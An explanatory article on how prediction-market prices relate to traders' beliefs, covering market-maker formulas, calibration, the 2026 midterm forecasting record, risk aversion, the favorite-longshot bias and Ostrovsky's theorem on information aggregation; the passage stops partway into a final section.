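# When Prediction Markets Fail: Traders Who Want More Than Money, and Traders Who Have Most of It

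## What is a prediction market, and why might its price be a good forecast?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on a future event, such as an election or next month's inflation figure. The usual contract pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Its price therefore lies between 0 and 100 cents, and people read it as a probability, so a price of 60 cents means a 60 percent chance. Economists have run such markets for research since the late 1980s. In 2026 the two largest public exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, handle billions of dollars of trades a month, according to Asterisk (2026), and news organizations quote their prices alongside polls.

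Anyone who reads a price as a probability is assuming that traders want to make money. Many also want a candidate to win, enjoy backing their own side, or would like the published number to make their cause look good. Some have far more to bet than others. To see how these motives and differences in wealth could affect a forecast, it helps to start with a single trade by someone who wants only money.

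### One trade

Suppose a contract on a candidate's victory costs 60 cents, and a trader believes the candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. The contract pays 1 dollar if the candidate wins and nothing otherwise, so the trader will either gain 40 cents or lose 60. The trader's expected gain is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 cents a contract, which is the difference between the 70 cents the trader thinks the contract is worth and its price. On 100 contracts, the trader pays 60 dollars and has an expected gain of 10 dollars, but will end up either 40 dollars richer or 60 dollars poorer. A trader who thinks the chance is 50 percent would consider the same price 10 cents too high and bet against the candidate.

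Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, an early survey of the field, call this a winner-take-all contract. They say its price can be read as a probability only if traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the expected gain and not about how widely the results vary. They consider this assumption reasonable when stakes are small. They also describe index contracts, which pay in proportion to a number, such as one cent for each percentage point of the vote. The price of that contract is a forecast of the vote share, not of who wins.

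### Two ways to set a price

On Kalshi and Polymarket, prices form in an order book, a public list of offers. One trader offers to buy at 58 cents, another offers to sell at 61, and a trade happens when somebody accepts a posted offer. Traders can bet against a contract without owning it. If one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the exchange holds the combined dollar and pays it to whoever is right. One trader's gain is the other's loss, apart from fees. Because every bet needs someone on the other side, a trader in a market with few participants may find nobody to trade with at a sensible price.

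An automated market maker gets round this by always quoting a price. It is a program with an operator's money behind it, and the operator accepts a limited loss in return for the forecast. The classic design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) credits to the economist Robin Hanson. The program keeps count of the Yes contracts (y) and No contracts (n) that it has sold. For an event with two outcomes, the formulas in *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, come down to these:

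C = b · ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Price of Yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trade costs the value of C after the trade minus its value before. The operator chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price.

In a new market with b = 100, y and n are both zero and a Yes contract costs 50 cents. The trader who believes the event has a 70 percent chance buys Yes contracts, each costing slightly more than the last, and stops when the price reaches 70 cents, after 84.7 contracts. Together they cost 100 × ln(3.333) − 100 × ln(2) = 51.08 dollars, or about 60 cents each. The trader makes 33.65 dollars if the event happens and loses 51.08 dollars if it does not, so at a 70 percent chance the expected gain is 8.23 dollars. Pushing the price to 80 cents would reduce the expected gain to 5.41 dollars, because the extra 54 contracts would cost about 75 cents each and the trader thinks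 they are worth 70. A trader who wants money, and has enough of it, therefore does best by moving the price to exactly the probability he or she believes.

The profit of 33.65 dollars equals 100 × ln(0.70/0.50). Every trade follows the same pattern, so a trader earns money by moving the forecast toward what happens and loses money by moving it away. If a second trader pulls the price back to 60 cents and the event then happens, that trader loses 100 × ln(0.70/0.60), or 15.42 dollars. The operator pays only for the net movement from 50 to 60 cents, or 18.23 dollars, and can never lose more than 100 × ln(2), or 69.31 dollars.

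Manifold, where people bet mostly play money, uses a different formula (Rasooly and Rozzi 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*). The program holds a stock of Yes and No shares and keeps the number of Yes shares multiplied by the number of No shares constant. If it starts with 100 of each, a trader who spends 50 units of the site's currency gets 83 Yes shares and raises the price from 50 to 69 percent.

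### Why an error should not last

A prediction market's price might be a good forecast because traders can profit by correcting its errors. If a contract costs 60 cents when the true chance is 70 percent, anyone who knows this can expect to gain 10 cents on each contract, and their buying pushes the price up until it reaches 70 cents. People who know something therefore have a reason to act on it quickly and to bet more when they are surer, while poll respondents gain nothing by being right. According to Wolfers and Zitzewitz, most traders can be foolish as long as rational traders make the marginal trade, the one that sets the price.

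They illustrate how quickly this happens with an episode from July 2003. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a research arm of the Pentagon, had planned a market on political risks abroad but dropped it after critics attacked it as "terrorism futures". The betting exchange Tradesports then listed a contract on whether John Poindexter, the admiral under pressure over the affair, would be out of office by the end of August. Early trading implied a 40 percent chance. Around lunchtime on July 31, reports began to cite Pentagon insiders who expected him to resign. Within minutes, and hours before the news spread widely, the price was near 80. It fell back toward 50 as August went on, then closed at 96 on the day he submitted his resignation letter. One successful example proves little about markets in general, but it shows how trading can bring new information into a price.

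The argument assumes, often without saying so, that traders want to make money and that those who could correct an error have enough money to do it. Suppose a candidate's supporters, out of loyalty, offer to buy 100,000 contracts at 80 cents when the true chance is 60 percent. A skeptic who sells to them has to put up 20 cents a contract and loses it if the candidate wins, so taking all the offers requires 20,000 dollars. If the skeptics have only 5,000 dollars between them, they can expect to double their money, but they fill just a quarter of the offers and the price stays at 80 cents, 20 points too high.

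Optimists usually answer, as Asterisk's essay does, that more bettors make a market more accurate. This is plausible when the new bettors want to make a profit. But in the previous example, another thousand loyal supporters would only add to the offers that the skeptics cannot afford to take.

Traders may also leave a wrong price alone if correcting it would earn them too little. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found prediction markets more accurate than poll-based models in the 2024 presidential race, but reports an exception in Kalshi's markets on individual House districts. Those markets ran for only six days and drew little trading, so the potential profit was small and accuracy suffered.

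### The venues

Most of the evidence on real-money and play-money markets comes from a few venues, which differ in why people trade and how much one person can stake.

| Venue | Years | Stakes | Most that one trader could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York betting markets | 1884–1940 | Cash, often through brokers | No cap |
| Iowa Electronic Markets | Since 1988 | Real money | 500 dollars |
| Intrade | Until 2013 | Real money | No low cap |
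| PredictIt | Since 2014 | Real money | 850 dollars per contract, through the 2024 election |
| Polymarket | Since 2020 | Real money, in cryptocurrency | No cap |
| Kalshi | Since 2021 | Real money | Varies, up to millions of dollars |
| Manifold | Since 2021 | Mostly play money | The trader's own balance |

The New York markets were a public spectacle, and Rasooly and Rozzi cite historical work by Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf on politicians who bet on themselves to look stronger. The University of Iowa built its market for research, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz put its typical turnover at tens of thousands of dollars per event. PredictIt, a project of a New Zealand university, also had a low cap on bets but drew a larger public. Intrade, an Irish exchange, let individuals bet much more. Polymarket handled about 7 billion dollars of trades in 2024.

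Manifold is unusual because its users can do little with their winnings except give them to charity. They also compete for places on leaderboards. Rasooly and Rozzi still found its prices very well calibrated and about as accurate as prices on more traditional platforms. The premise that traders correct errors to make money is therefore a little too narrow, since a trader who wants to be seen to be right will correct them too.

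### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecast of 70 percent cannot be right or wrong about one event, so calibration has to be measured over many. If 200 contracts traded near 70 cents and about 140 of them paid out, prices at that level were calibrated. If 170 paid out, the prices were too low.

For the same reason, one upset does not refute a market. In August 2026 the underdog won a Wisconsin race in which Kalshi's price had implied a 95 percent chance for the favorite, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied that "5% is not 0%," which is true but could be said after any upset. Only a count over many such favorites can show whether one in twenty of them loses or one in eight. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, mainly from Kalshi, and concluded that calibration depends on the subject, the time left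 before the event and how much people trade, so a price of 62 cents can stand for different probabilities in different markets.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but useless, for example by giving both candidates 50 percent in every two-way race. The Brier score rewards both calibration and confidence in the right outcome. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 70 percent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

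A forecaster scores zero only by being certain and right. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, mistakenly writes that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0, but a calibrated 70 percent forecast scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. Easy races lower everyone's score, so scores are most informative when forecasters face the same events. Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy* gives Kalshi and Polymarket a combined score of 0.08 one day before elections, which is hard to judge without a rival's score on the same contests.

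### The record, up to the midterms of 2026

In the last week before four presidential elections, Iowa's index contracts missed the parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup poll. Wolfers and Zitzewitz, who report these figures, concede that a raw poll is not very hard to beat. Prediction markets have been roughly as accurate as professional forecasters. In the first year of a market that Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank ran on economic statistics, its forecasts of monthly US job growth were off by an average of 72,200 jobs, compared with 71,100 for the survey consensus. Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and unemployment had almost the same errors as the Bloomberg consensus, according to a working paper that Fortune (2026) described in January. Kalshi claims in its own study that its errors on inflation were 40 percent smaller than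 those of the consensus.

The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 were a much larger test. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) put Kalshi's election trading in that cycle at more than $2.5 billion, compared with $1.3 billion in the 2024 cycle, which included a presidential race. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as the prices had implied. The main miss was the Senate race in South Carolina. Reuters' *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026) reported that both exchanges gave the Republican, Darline Graham, a 70 percent chance on the afternoon of the vote, but she lost. A month earlier, Polymarket had done worse in Brazil. Forster's *Nate Silver Reveals ‘Insane’ Pattern in Final Election Forecasts* (2026) notes that it gave Flávio Bolsonaro about an 80 percent chance on election day, but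 Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat him with 51.8 percent of the vote.

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, celebrated the midterms by pointing out that market favorites had won 479 of the first 487 races. This hit rate cannot show that the prices were good probabilities, because it would have been the same whether every favorite was priced at 55 cents or at 99. If the favorites had averaged 90 cents, calibrated prices would have produced about 438 wins, and 479 would suggest that traders had been too timid. Nate Silver, who builds election models from polls, did complain that the markets were too timid. Boniello (2026), in *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*, quotes his reply that the better models "were more confident about the outcome than the markets" and got there sooner.

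The final numbers on control of Congress support his claim. The percentages below are the chances of a Democratic majority, and Morris computed the Brier scores.

| Forecaster | House | Brier score | Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (Morris's model) | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin (Silver's model) | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
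| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

The markets did better than several other models, including that of *The Economist*, which gave each party a 50% chance of winning the Senate. Morris adds that his forecast for each chamber beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from August 1. However, he is grading his own model, and the 95 days are weak evidence because they all score forecasts of the same two results, which were largely decided by one national swing. Since Democrats won both chambers, any forecaster who always put their chances one point above Kalshi's would have beaten it every day.

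The order reverses in a broader test that uses individual districts. *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) compared Polymarket with Silver's model, FLIPR, on the day before the vote in the 415 House races that had both a forecast and a result. Polymarket did better, scoring 0.0249 to the model's 0.0285. The gap is about 1.5 standard errors, which McClure calls an advantage but not a decisive one. That figure may overstate the evidence for Polymarket, because the calculation treats the districts as independent and the three largest differences were all in North Carolina.

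In most districts the two differed little. According to Forster, Silver said on election day that his Senate forecasts and the market prices differed by only 3 points in the average state. His explanation is that the polls and models supplied the direction, and traders were smart enough to trust them. If he is right, the markets were accurate in 2026 partly because traders had read the models and bet accordingly, so comparing the markets' accuracy with the models' cannot show how much the traders added.

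## When does the price equal what traders believe on average?

Traders who have read the same polls and models can still disagree, but the market has only one price. Whether that price equals the average of their beliefs, as people often assume, depends on how much each trader bets. That depends on how traders feel about risk, even if they care only about money and all have the same amount of it.

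Researchers left this point vague for about 15 years. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, complained that studies of prediction markets contained no formal analysis of how the markets combine opinions, and he supplied one.

### Traders who bet their whole budget

Manski's traders are risk-neutral, have fixed budgets, and are each too small to move the price. A trader bets the whole budget whenever the price differs from his or her belief, because every extra contract adds to the expected gain. Someone who puts the chance at 61 percent therefore buys as many contracts at 60 cents as someone with the same budget who is certain.

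Suppose 100 traders have 12 dollars each and the price is 60 cents. A trader who thinks the event is more than 60% likely buys 20 Yes contracts, and a trader who thinks it is less likely buys 30 No contracts at 40 cents. Each Yes contract must be matched with a No contract, and the numbers are equal only if 60 traders want Yes and 40 want No, which makes 1,200 contracts on each side. If 70 traders wanted Yes, they would ask for 1,400 contracts while the other 30 asked for only 900, and the price of Yes would rise.

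The same reasoning works at any price. Let p be the price, y each trader's budget and s the share of traders whose belief is above p. Demand per trader is sy/p for Yes contracts and (1 − s)y/(1 − p) for No contracts. The two are equal when s(1 − p) = (1 − s)p, which simplifies to:

s = p

So a price of 60 cents means that 60 percent of traders put the chance above 60 percent, but it does not show how far above. The mean belief is lowest if those traders put the chance just above 60 percent and the other 40 percent think the event is impossible, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36. It is highest if 60 percent of traders are certain of the event and the rest put the chance just under 60 percent, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. A price of 60 cents therefore fits any mean belief between 36 and 84 percent. At a price of p dollars, the mean belief lies between p² and 2p − p². This range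 is widest at 50 cents, from 25 to 75 percent, and much narrower at 95 cents, from about 90 to almost 100 percent.

Manski's example is a Tradesports contract on whether Saddam Hussein would be out of power by June 2003. In early October 2002 it cost 75 cents, and other economists had interpreted such prices as the probability of war. Under Manski's assumptions, the price implied only that the traders' mean belief was between 56 and 94 percent.

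Letting traders learn from the price does not remove the problem. A trader who starts out thinking Yes is 80 percent likely, sees a price of 60 cents and comes down to 70 percent still bets the whole budget on Yes. If all traders move their beliefs toward the price without crossing it, the mean belief changes but the price does not.

Manski concluded that it might be better to ask informed people for their probabilities directly, and to pay them for accuracy if necessary. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) gives this some support. Forecasts that combined market prices with people's stated probabilities were significantly more accurate than the prices alone, so the prices had missed some of what people knew.

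### Traders who hold some money back

Most people wouldn't bet everything they have on a difference of one percentage point between the price and their own estimate. They are risk-averse, meaning that a dollar is worth more to them when they are poor than when they are rich, so they bet a little when they think the price is slightly wrong and more when they think it is very wrong. Economists often describe this with a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written γ, which is higher for more cautious traders. The marginal value of money, meaning how much one more dollar is worth to a trader, is then proportional to 1/wealth^γ. If γ is 0, a dollar is always worth the same and the trader is risk-neutral. If γ is 1, doubling a trader's wealth halves the value of another dollar.

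In *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, Gjerstad (2004) recalculated the price for traders like these. He also objected to the beliefs required at the ends of Manski's interval. One end, for example, requires 60 percent of traders to be certain and everyone else's belief to be just below the price. It is more plausible that beliefs cluster around one value and thin out on either side. Gjerstad tried five such sets of beliefs, the narrowest spread over 60 percentage points. With γ between 0.68 and 0.97, a range he took from an earlier study of investors, the price was always within 0.8 cents of the mean belief.

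Wolfers and Zitzewitz reached a similar conclusion in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006). When they spread traders' beliefs evenly over 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the mean belief for risk-averse traders. Doubling the spread widened the gap, but it stayed small at ordinary levels of risk aversion. The gap was smallest for prices between 20 and 80 cents and largest for prices near $0 or $1.

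They also tested a real case, the 2004 presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls found that about 62 percent of the public thought he was likelier to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed that traders' beliefs resembled the public's and looked for distributions of belief that fit both the price and the polls. Under seven assumptions about risk and three about the shape of the distribution, the mean belief came out between 54.2 and 58.6 percent. Manski's interval for the same price runs from 30 to 80 percent. But this was an easy test, because the models differ least when the price is close to 50 cents.

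Data on beliefs are scarce. The best that Wolfers and Zitzewitz found came from a free contest in which players made 1.4 million estimates of American football teams' chances of winning over four seasons. Market prices were close to the players' mean estimate but slightly further from 50 cents, which fits traders with a γ of about 5. Comparing a consumer survey about the stock market with option prices suggested a γ of 1 or 2. Neither set of estimates came from the traders themselves, so these figures are only a rough guide to how cautious traders are.

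Manski had written that his assumptions "may constitute a best-case scenario" for reading prices, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz called them the worst case. They agree on the mathematics. Manski (2005), in his final version, accepts the results for risk-averse traders but insists that the price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together.

Manski's model is more realistic than it looks when bets are small. Suppose a trader with 50,000 dollars and a γ of 1, which is fairly cautious, thinks a 60-cent contract is worth 61 cents. The formula derived below implies that this trader would want to spend 1,250 dollars. The Iowa Electronic Markets cap is 500 dollars, so the trader would bet the maximum, as would anyone with the same wealth and a stronger opinion. Manski's traders behave the same way. Small stakes therefore make it reasonable to treat traders as risk-neutral, but the price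 can differ most from traders' mean belief when they are risk-neutral.

The less traders disagree, the closer the price is to their mean belief. If beliefs are spread evenly between 40 and 100 percent, the mean is 70 percent and Manski's condition gives a price of 62.5 cents. If they are spread evenly between 65 and 75 percent, the mean is the same but the price is 68.2 cents. A reader who knows that traders broadly agree can therefore treat the price as roughly their mean belief without knowing much about their attitude to risk.

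### The case where the match is exact

When γ is 1, the price equals the mean belief exactly. The trader's utility, the value he or she places on a given amount of money, is then the logarithm of wealth.

Suppose a trader has wealth w, believes that the event has probability q, and buys x contracts at price p. The trader ends up with w + x(1 − p) if the event happens and w − xp if it does not. One more contract gains 1 − p dollars in the first outcome and loses p dollars in the second. With logarithmic utility a dollar is worth 1/wealth, so the trader stops buying when the expected benefit of another contract equals its expected cost:

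q(1 − p) / (w + x(1 − p)) = (1 − q)p / (w − xp)

Solving for x gives the number of contracts that the trader wants:

x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

A negative x means the trader bets against the event. For a given price and wealth, demand rises in a straight line with belief, so a trader whose belief is 20 points above the price buys twice as much as one whose belief is 10 points above it. The market balances when the demands add to zero. If everyone has the same wealth, that happens when the differences q − p add to zero, which makes p the mean of the beliefs.

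For example, three traders with logarithmic utility each have 120 dollars, and they put the chance of an event at 90, 50 and 40 percent, for a mean of 60. At 60 cents, the optimist wants 150 Yes contracts and the other two want 50 and 100 No contracts, so the orders match and the price equals the mean belief. If the same traders were risk-neutral, the price would be 50 cents. The optimist would spend all 120 dollars on 240 Yes contracts, the most pessimistic trader would spend 120 dollars on 240 No contracts, and the one in the middle would have no reason to trade. With logarithmic utility, the optimist buys more Yes contracts the further their belief is above the price, while a risk-neutral optimist spends everything however small the gap.

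Gjerstad and Wolfers and Zitzewitz all proved that logarithmic utility is enough. He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, proved that nothing else will do: if traders share one utility function and the same wealth, the price equals the mean belief for every possible distribution of beliefs only if that function is logarithmic. The reason is the straight line. When demand bends upward as belief rises, optimists buy more than equally distant pessimists sell, and the price ends up above the mean. He and Treich show that, when traders nearly agree, the bend in demand has the sign of:

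(1 − 2p)(P − 2A)

Here A is −u″/u′, the usual measure of risk aversion for a utility function u, and P is −u‴/u″, which economists call prudence. The bend disappears at every price only if P = 2A, and only the logarithm satisfies this at every level of wealth. The factor 1 − 2p is zero at 50 cents, so the choice of utility function matters little near that price.

Their other theorem is that if traders' beliefs are symmetric about one half, with, for example, one trader at 30 percent for every trader at 70 percent, the price equals the mean belief for any risk-averse utility function that allows only one balancing price. Swapping the labels Yes and No would leave such a market unchanged, so both contracts must cost 50 cents. An earlier draft, *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy* (2012), also claimed that only symmetric beliefs have this property. Its proof showed only that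 the price differs from the mean for one family of asymmetric beliefs, so other asymmetric beliefs could still have the property. The published theorem does not include the 2012 claim.

Both theorems require traders to differ only in their beliefs. In one of He and Treich's examples, one trader puts the chance at 10 percent and the other at 90 percent, and the optimist is three times as risk-averse as the pessimist. The price is 25 cents, although the mean belief is 50 percent. The logarithmic result can also fail if traders have an outside stake in the event or if richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones.

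In a contest with more than two candidates, a candidate's price can differ from the traders' average belief even when they all agree on that candidate's chance. Suppose two traders agree that candidate A has a 40 percent chance, but one gives B 10 percent and C 50 percent while the other gives B 50 and C 10. Under a common alternative to logarithmic utility, in which a trader's appetite for risk does not change with wealth, A's price is 47 cents by He and Treich's formula. The traders use much of their money to bet against each other on B and C, which leaves those contracts too cheap and A's too expensive. If the exchange listed only a contract on A, its price would be 40 cents. With logarithmic utility, the price is 40 cents in both markets.

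### Why long shots may cost too much

Gamblers at racetracks have long tended to lose more on unlikely winners than on likely ones, because bets on unlikely winners cost more than their chances justify and bets on likely ones cost less. Economists call this the favorite-longshot bias. One common explanation is that bettors enjoy risk. Disagreement among bettors can produce the same pattern even if they don't enjoy risk, as Mukhtar Ali suggested in a 1977 study of horse races.

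This happens because a dollar buys more contracts on the cheaper side. At a price of 10 cents, it buys ten Yes contracts but only 1.1 No contracts. If equal numbers of risk-neutral traders think the price is too low and too high, the optimists want nine times as many contracts as the pessimists, so the price rises. When beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent, Manski's condition gives a price of 16.7 cents, although the mean belief is 10 percent. If that mean is right, Yes buyers lose 40 percent of their money on average.

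Greater risk aversion weakens this effect and eventually reverses it. He and Treich prove that when beliefs are symmetric about their mean, the price lies between the mean and 50 cents if γ is below 1, and further from 50 cents than the mean if γ is above 1. Traders can therefore be risk-averse and still produce the bias, as long as they are less risk-averse than a trader with logarithmic utility. The rule can fail when beliefs are asymmetric. If 75 percent of traders say 10 percent, the rest say 90 percent and γ is one half, the mean is 30 percent but the price is 27.2 cents, so the long shot is too cheap.

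The bias exists on the large exchanges, but not consistently. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found clear evidence of it in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, where cheap contracts won far less often than their buyers needed to break even. Whether it appears on Polymarket depends on how one measures it. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million trades between November 2022 and March 2026 and calculated what buyers would have earned, before fees, by holding their contracts to the end.

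| Weighting | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract equally | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar equally | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Each event equally | +4.1% | +0.39% |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Long shots did worse in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most money, so the first two rows are negative even though buyers of long shots did well in the average event. The return per dollar is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −47 to +8 percent. The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency but absent in sports, where buyers of long shots made money on average.

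These percentages overstate how wrong the prices were as forecasts. The average long shot cost 1.17 cents, so a 19 percent loss means prices were too high by about a quarter of a percentage point. The errors were far larger in the middle of the price range. With each contract weighted equally, those bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out about 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out about 7 points more often.

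Disagreement alone is an unlikely explanation for errors that large. For Manski's model with evenly spread beliefs to produce a 7-point gap at about 62 cents, traders would have to be fully risk-neutral and hold beliefs spanning nearly 60 percentage points. Any realistic risk aversion would shrink the gap. Either Polymarket's traders disagree enormously, or something else is also pushing prices toward 50 cents, such as mistakes that many of them share.

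Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe do not settle what causes the bias. Their results count against the idea that a fixed group of thrill-seekers bears the losses. The tenth of accounts with the strongest past taste for long shots made 27 percent of the next month's purchases, but lost 22 percent on them, compared with 20 percent for everyone else. They consider their findings consistent with an explanation based on disagreement, which they did not test because trading records do not contain beliefs. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* reports that the bias in daily temperature markets changes with the time left before settlement. This would fit the disagreement explanation if traders' beliefs converge as the day's readings come in, but it would also fit several others.

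### When the average itself is wrong

A price that equals the mean belief is a good forecast only if the mean belief is accurate. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest treating each belief as the truth plus random noise. Averaging then removes most of the noise, because one trader's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but it doesn't remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. If the true chance is 60 percent and traders' beliefs are scattered around an average of 70 percent, a market of logarithmic traders will settle at 70 cents.

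People's predictions about personal goals may be an example of this. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve goals they set for themselves. Anyone who noticed the error could have profited by betting against the optimists, but traders who share a mistaken belief think the price is fair, so they don't bet against it.

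## When does the market pool information that no single trader has?

The average of traders' beliefs can be a poor forecast even if none of them has made a mistake, because each may have seen different evidence. Suppose an event is 50 percent likely, and two traders each read a separate report that is right 80 percent of the time. Both reports predict the event. Each trader now puts the chance at 80 percent, so their average belief is also 80 percent. Someone who had read both reports would put it at 94 percent, because two independent reports are 16 times as likely to both be right as to both be wrong. A market pools information if its price reaches the probability that a person who had seen all the evidence would give.

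Manski's traders simply bet on what they believed. To pool information, traders also have to work out what other people's trades imply.

### How one trade informs the next

*Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2024) gives an example with two traders and a contract on Brexit, Britain's departure from the European Union. Voters may choose or reject Brexit, or the government may cancel the referendum. The contract pays $1 only if voters choose Brexit. The first trader knows whether the government will cancel the referendum, but not how people will vote. The second trader knows only whether voters will reject Brexit.

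Suppose a vote for Brexit, a vote against it and a cancelled vote are equally likely at the outset, voters are in fact going to choose Brexit, and an automated market maker opens at 33 cents. The first trader knows only that the vote will go ahead, so she puts the chance of Brexit at 50 percent and buys until the price is 50 cents. The second trader knows only that there won't be a vote against Brexit, so he also starts at 50 percent. But he can infer from the price of 50 cents that the vote will go ahead, because the first trader would have pushed the price to zero if she had known of a cancellation. Combining this with what he already knew, he buys until the price is close to 1 dollar, even though the two traders' initial beliefs averaged 50 percent.

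Both traders profit from revealing what they know, and the market's operator pays those profits. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule with b = 100, the first trader earns 100 × ln(0.50/0.333), or $40.55, and the second earns up to 100 × ln(1/0.50), or $69.31.

### When the price has no reason to move

Now suppose that two traders each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and a contract pays 1 dollar if the coins match. Whether a trader sees heads or tails, the other coin is equally likely to match it or not, so each trader puts the chance of a match at 50 percent. At a price of 50 cents, neither expects to profit from a trade. Their decision not to trade reveals nothing about the coins, since each would have done the same however their coin had landed. The price stays at 50 cents, although the two traders together know whether the coins match.

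A contract on whether two companies will choose the same technical standard could have this problem if an insider at each company knew only that company's choice.

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, discusses an equivalent example from a 1982 paper by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis. He points out that a small change in the probabilities would let honest traders pool their information. If each coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, a trader who sees heads thinks the contract is worth 51 cents and one who sees tails thinks it is worth 49, so the first trade shows how that trader's coin landed. But with b = 100, moving the price from 50 to 51 cents has an expected gain of only 2 cents, and the other trader can then make at least 67 dollars. A small fee, or the hope that the other trader will go first, could be enough to prevent the trade.

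A better contract would also solve the problem. If a contract pays only when both coins show heads, a trader who sees tails pushes its price to zero and a trader who sees heads does not, so each trader's trades reveal which side their coin shows. An operator who wants to know whether the coins match could list one contract on two heads and another on two tails, then add the prices.

### Ostrovsky's theorem

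Ostrovsky worked out which contracts can get stuck in this way. Let ω be the true state of the world, X(ω) the contract's payout in that state, and Π_i(ω) the set of states that trader i cannot tell apart from the true one. The contract is non-separable if there are some probabilities P for the states and some price v such that

E_P[X | Π_i(ω)] = v for every trader i and every state ω with P(ω) > 0,

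while X(ω) differs from v in at least one of those states. In words, every trader's estimate equals the price whatever that trader has seen, yet the price can still be wrong. The coin contract meets this definition with v = 0.50. If no such probabilities and price exist, the contract is separable.

The theorem says that if a contract is separable, then in every equilibrium its price y_k after k rounds of trading approaches its true value:

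y_k → X(ω) in probability, as k → ∞

In an equilibrium, no trader could expect to earn more by changing strategy. The formula applies when the traders' combined information settles the answer. If that information leaves some uncertainty, the price approaches the probability that someone who had all of it would give. For a non-separable contract, pooling fails in at least one equilibrium for at least one set of starting probabilities.

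The traders in the theorem have a common prior, meaning they start with the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since. They are risk-neutral, and they are strategic, so they consider how each trade will affect the price and what it will reveal. There may be only a few of them, and they can trade infinitely many times before the market closes. Ostrovsky proves the result for market scoring rules and for Kyle's 1985 model of a market with noise traders.

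The proof uses an imaginary outsider who knows the traders' strategies and watches every price. This person's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settle while the contract could still be worth either 0 or 1 dollar, then some trader must have an estimate that differs from the price, because the contract is separable. That trader could profit by trading in that round and in every later one. A trader who wants money would not forgo that profit forever, so the market cannot be in equilibrium.

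This argument is about the price at the end of trading, and earlier prices may be much less informative. Chen, Gao and colleagues note in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* that a trader who can trade several times may hide information at first to make a larger profit later. According to Ostrovsky, earlier studies of the logarithmic rule found that whether traders do this depends on how their information fits together. If each trader has an independent, imperfect reading of the same fact, like the two reports above, revealing it at once is an equilibrium. If their pieces of information are unrelated and only the combination gives the answer, traders generally have a reason to hold back, and no fixed number of rounds is sure to reveal all the information.

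Many useful contracts are separable. A contract that pays in exactly one state of the world is always separable, however information is divided among the traders. A contract is also separable if its payout depends on the sum of the traders' pieces of information and never falls as that sum rises. For example, if each trader knows one region's vote count, a contract on who wins the national popular vote is separable because the winner depends on the sum of those counts. The coin contract is not separable, because seeing heads rather than tails raises the payout if the other coin shows heads and lowers it if the other coin shows tails.

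An operator may be unable to check whether a contract is separable. The same contract can be separable or not depending on who knows what, as *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) emphasizes, and the operator usually wants a market because nobody knows where the information is. More research by traders can help. If either trader in the coin example could see both coins, that trader would know the answer and the contract would be separable.

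### Caution, vague beliefs and hard puzzles

*Information Aggregation and Allocative Efficiency in Smooth Markets* proves that risk-averse traders also pool their information if their holdings eventually settle down and prices meet a smoothness condition. Ostrovsky notes that an early version of this work required more than separability.

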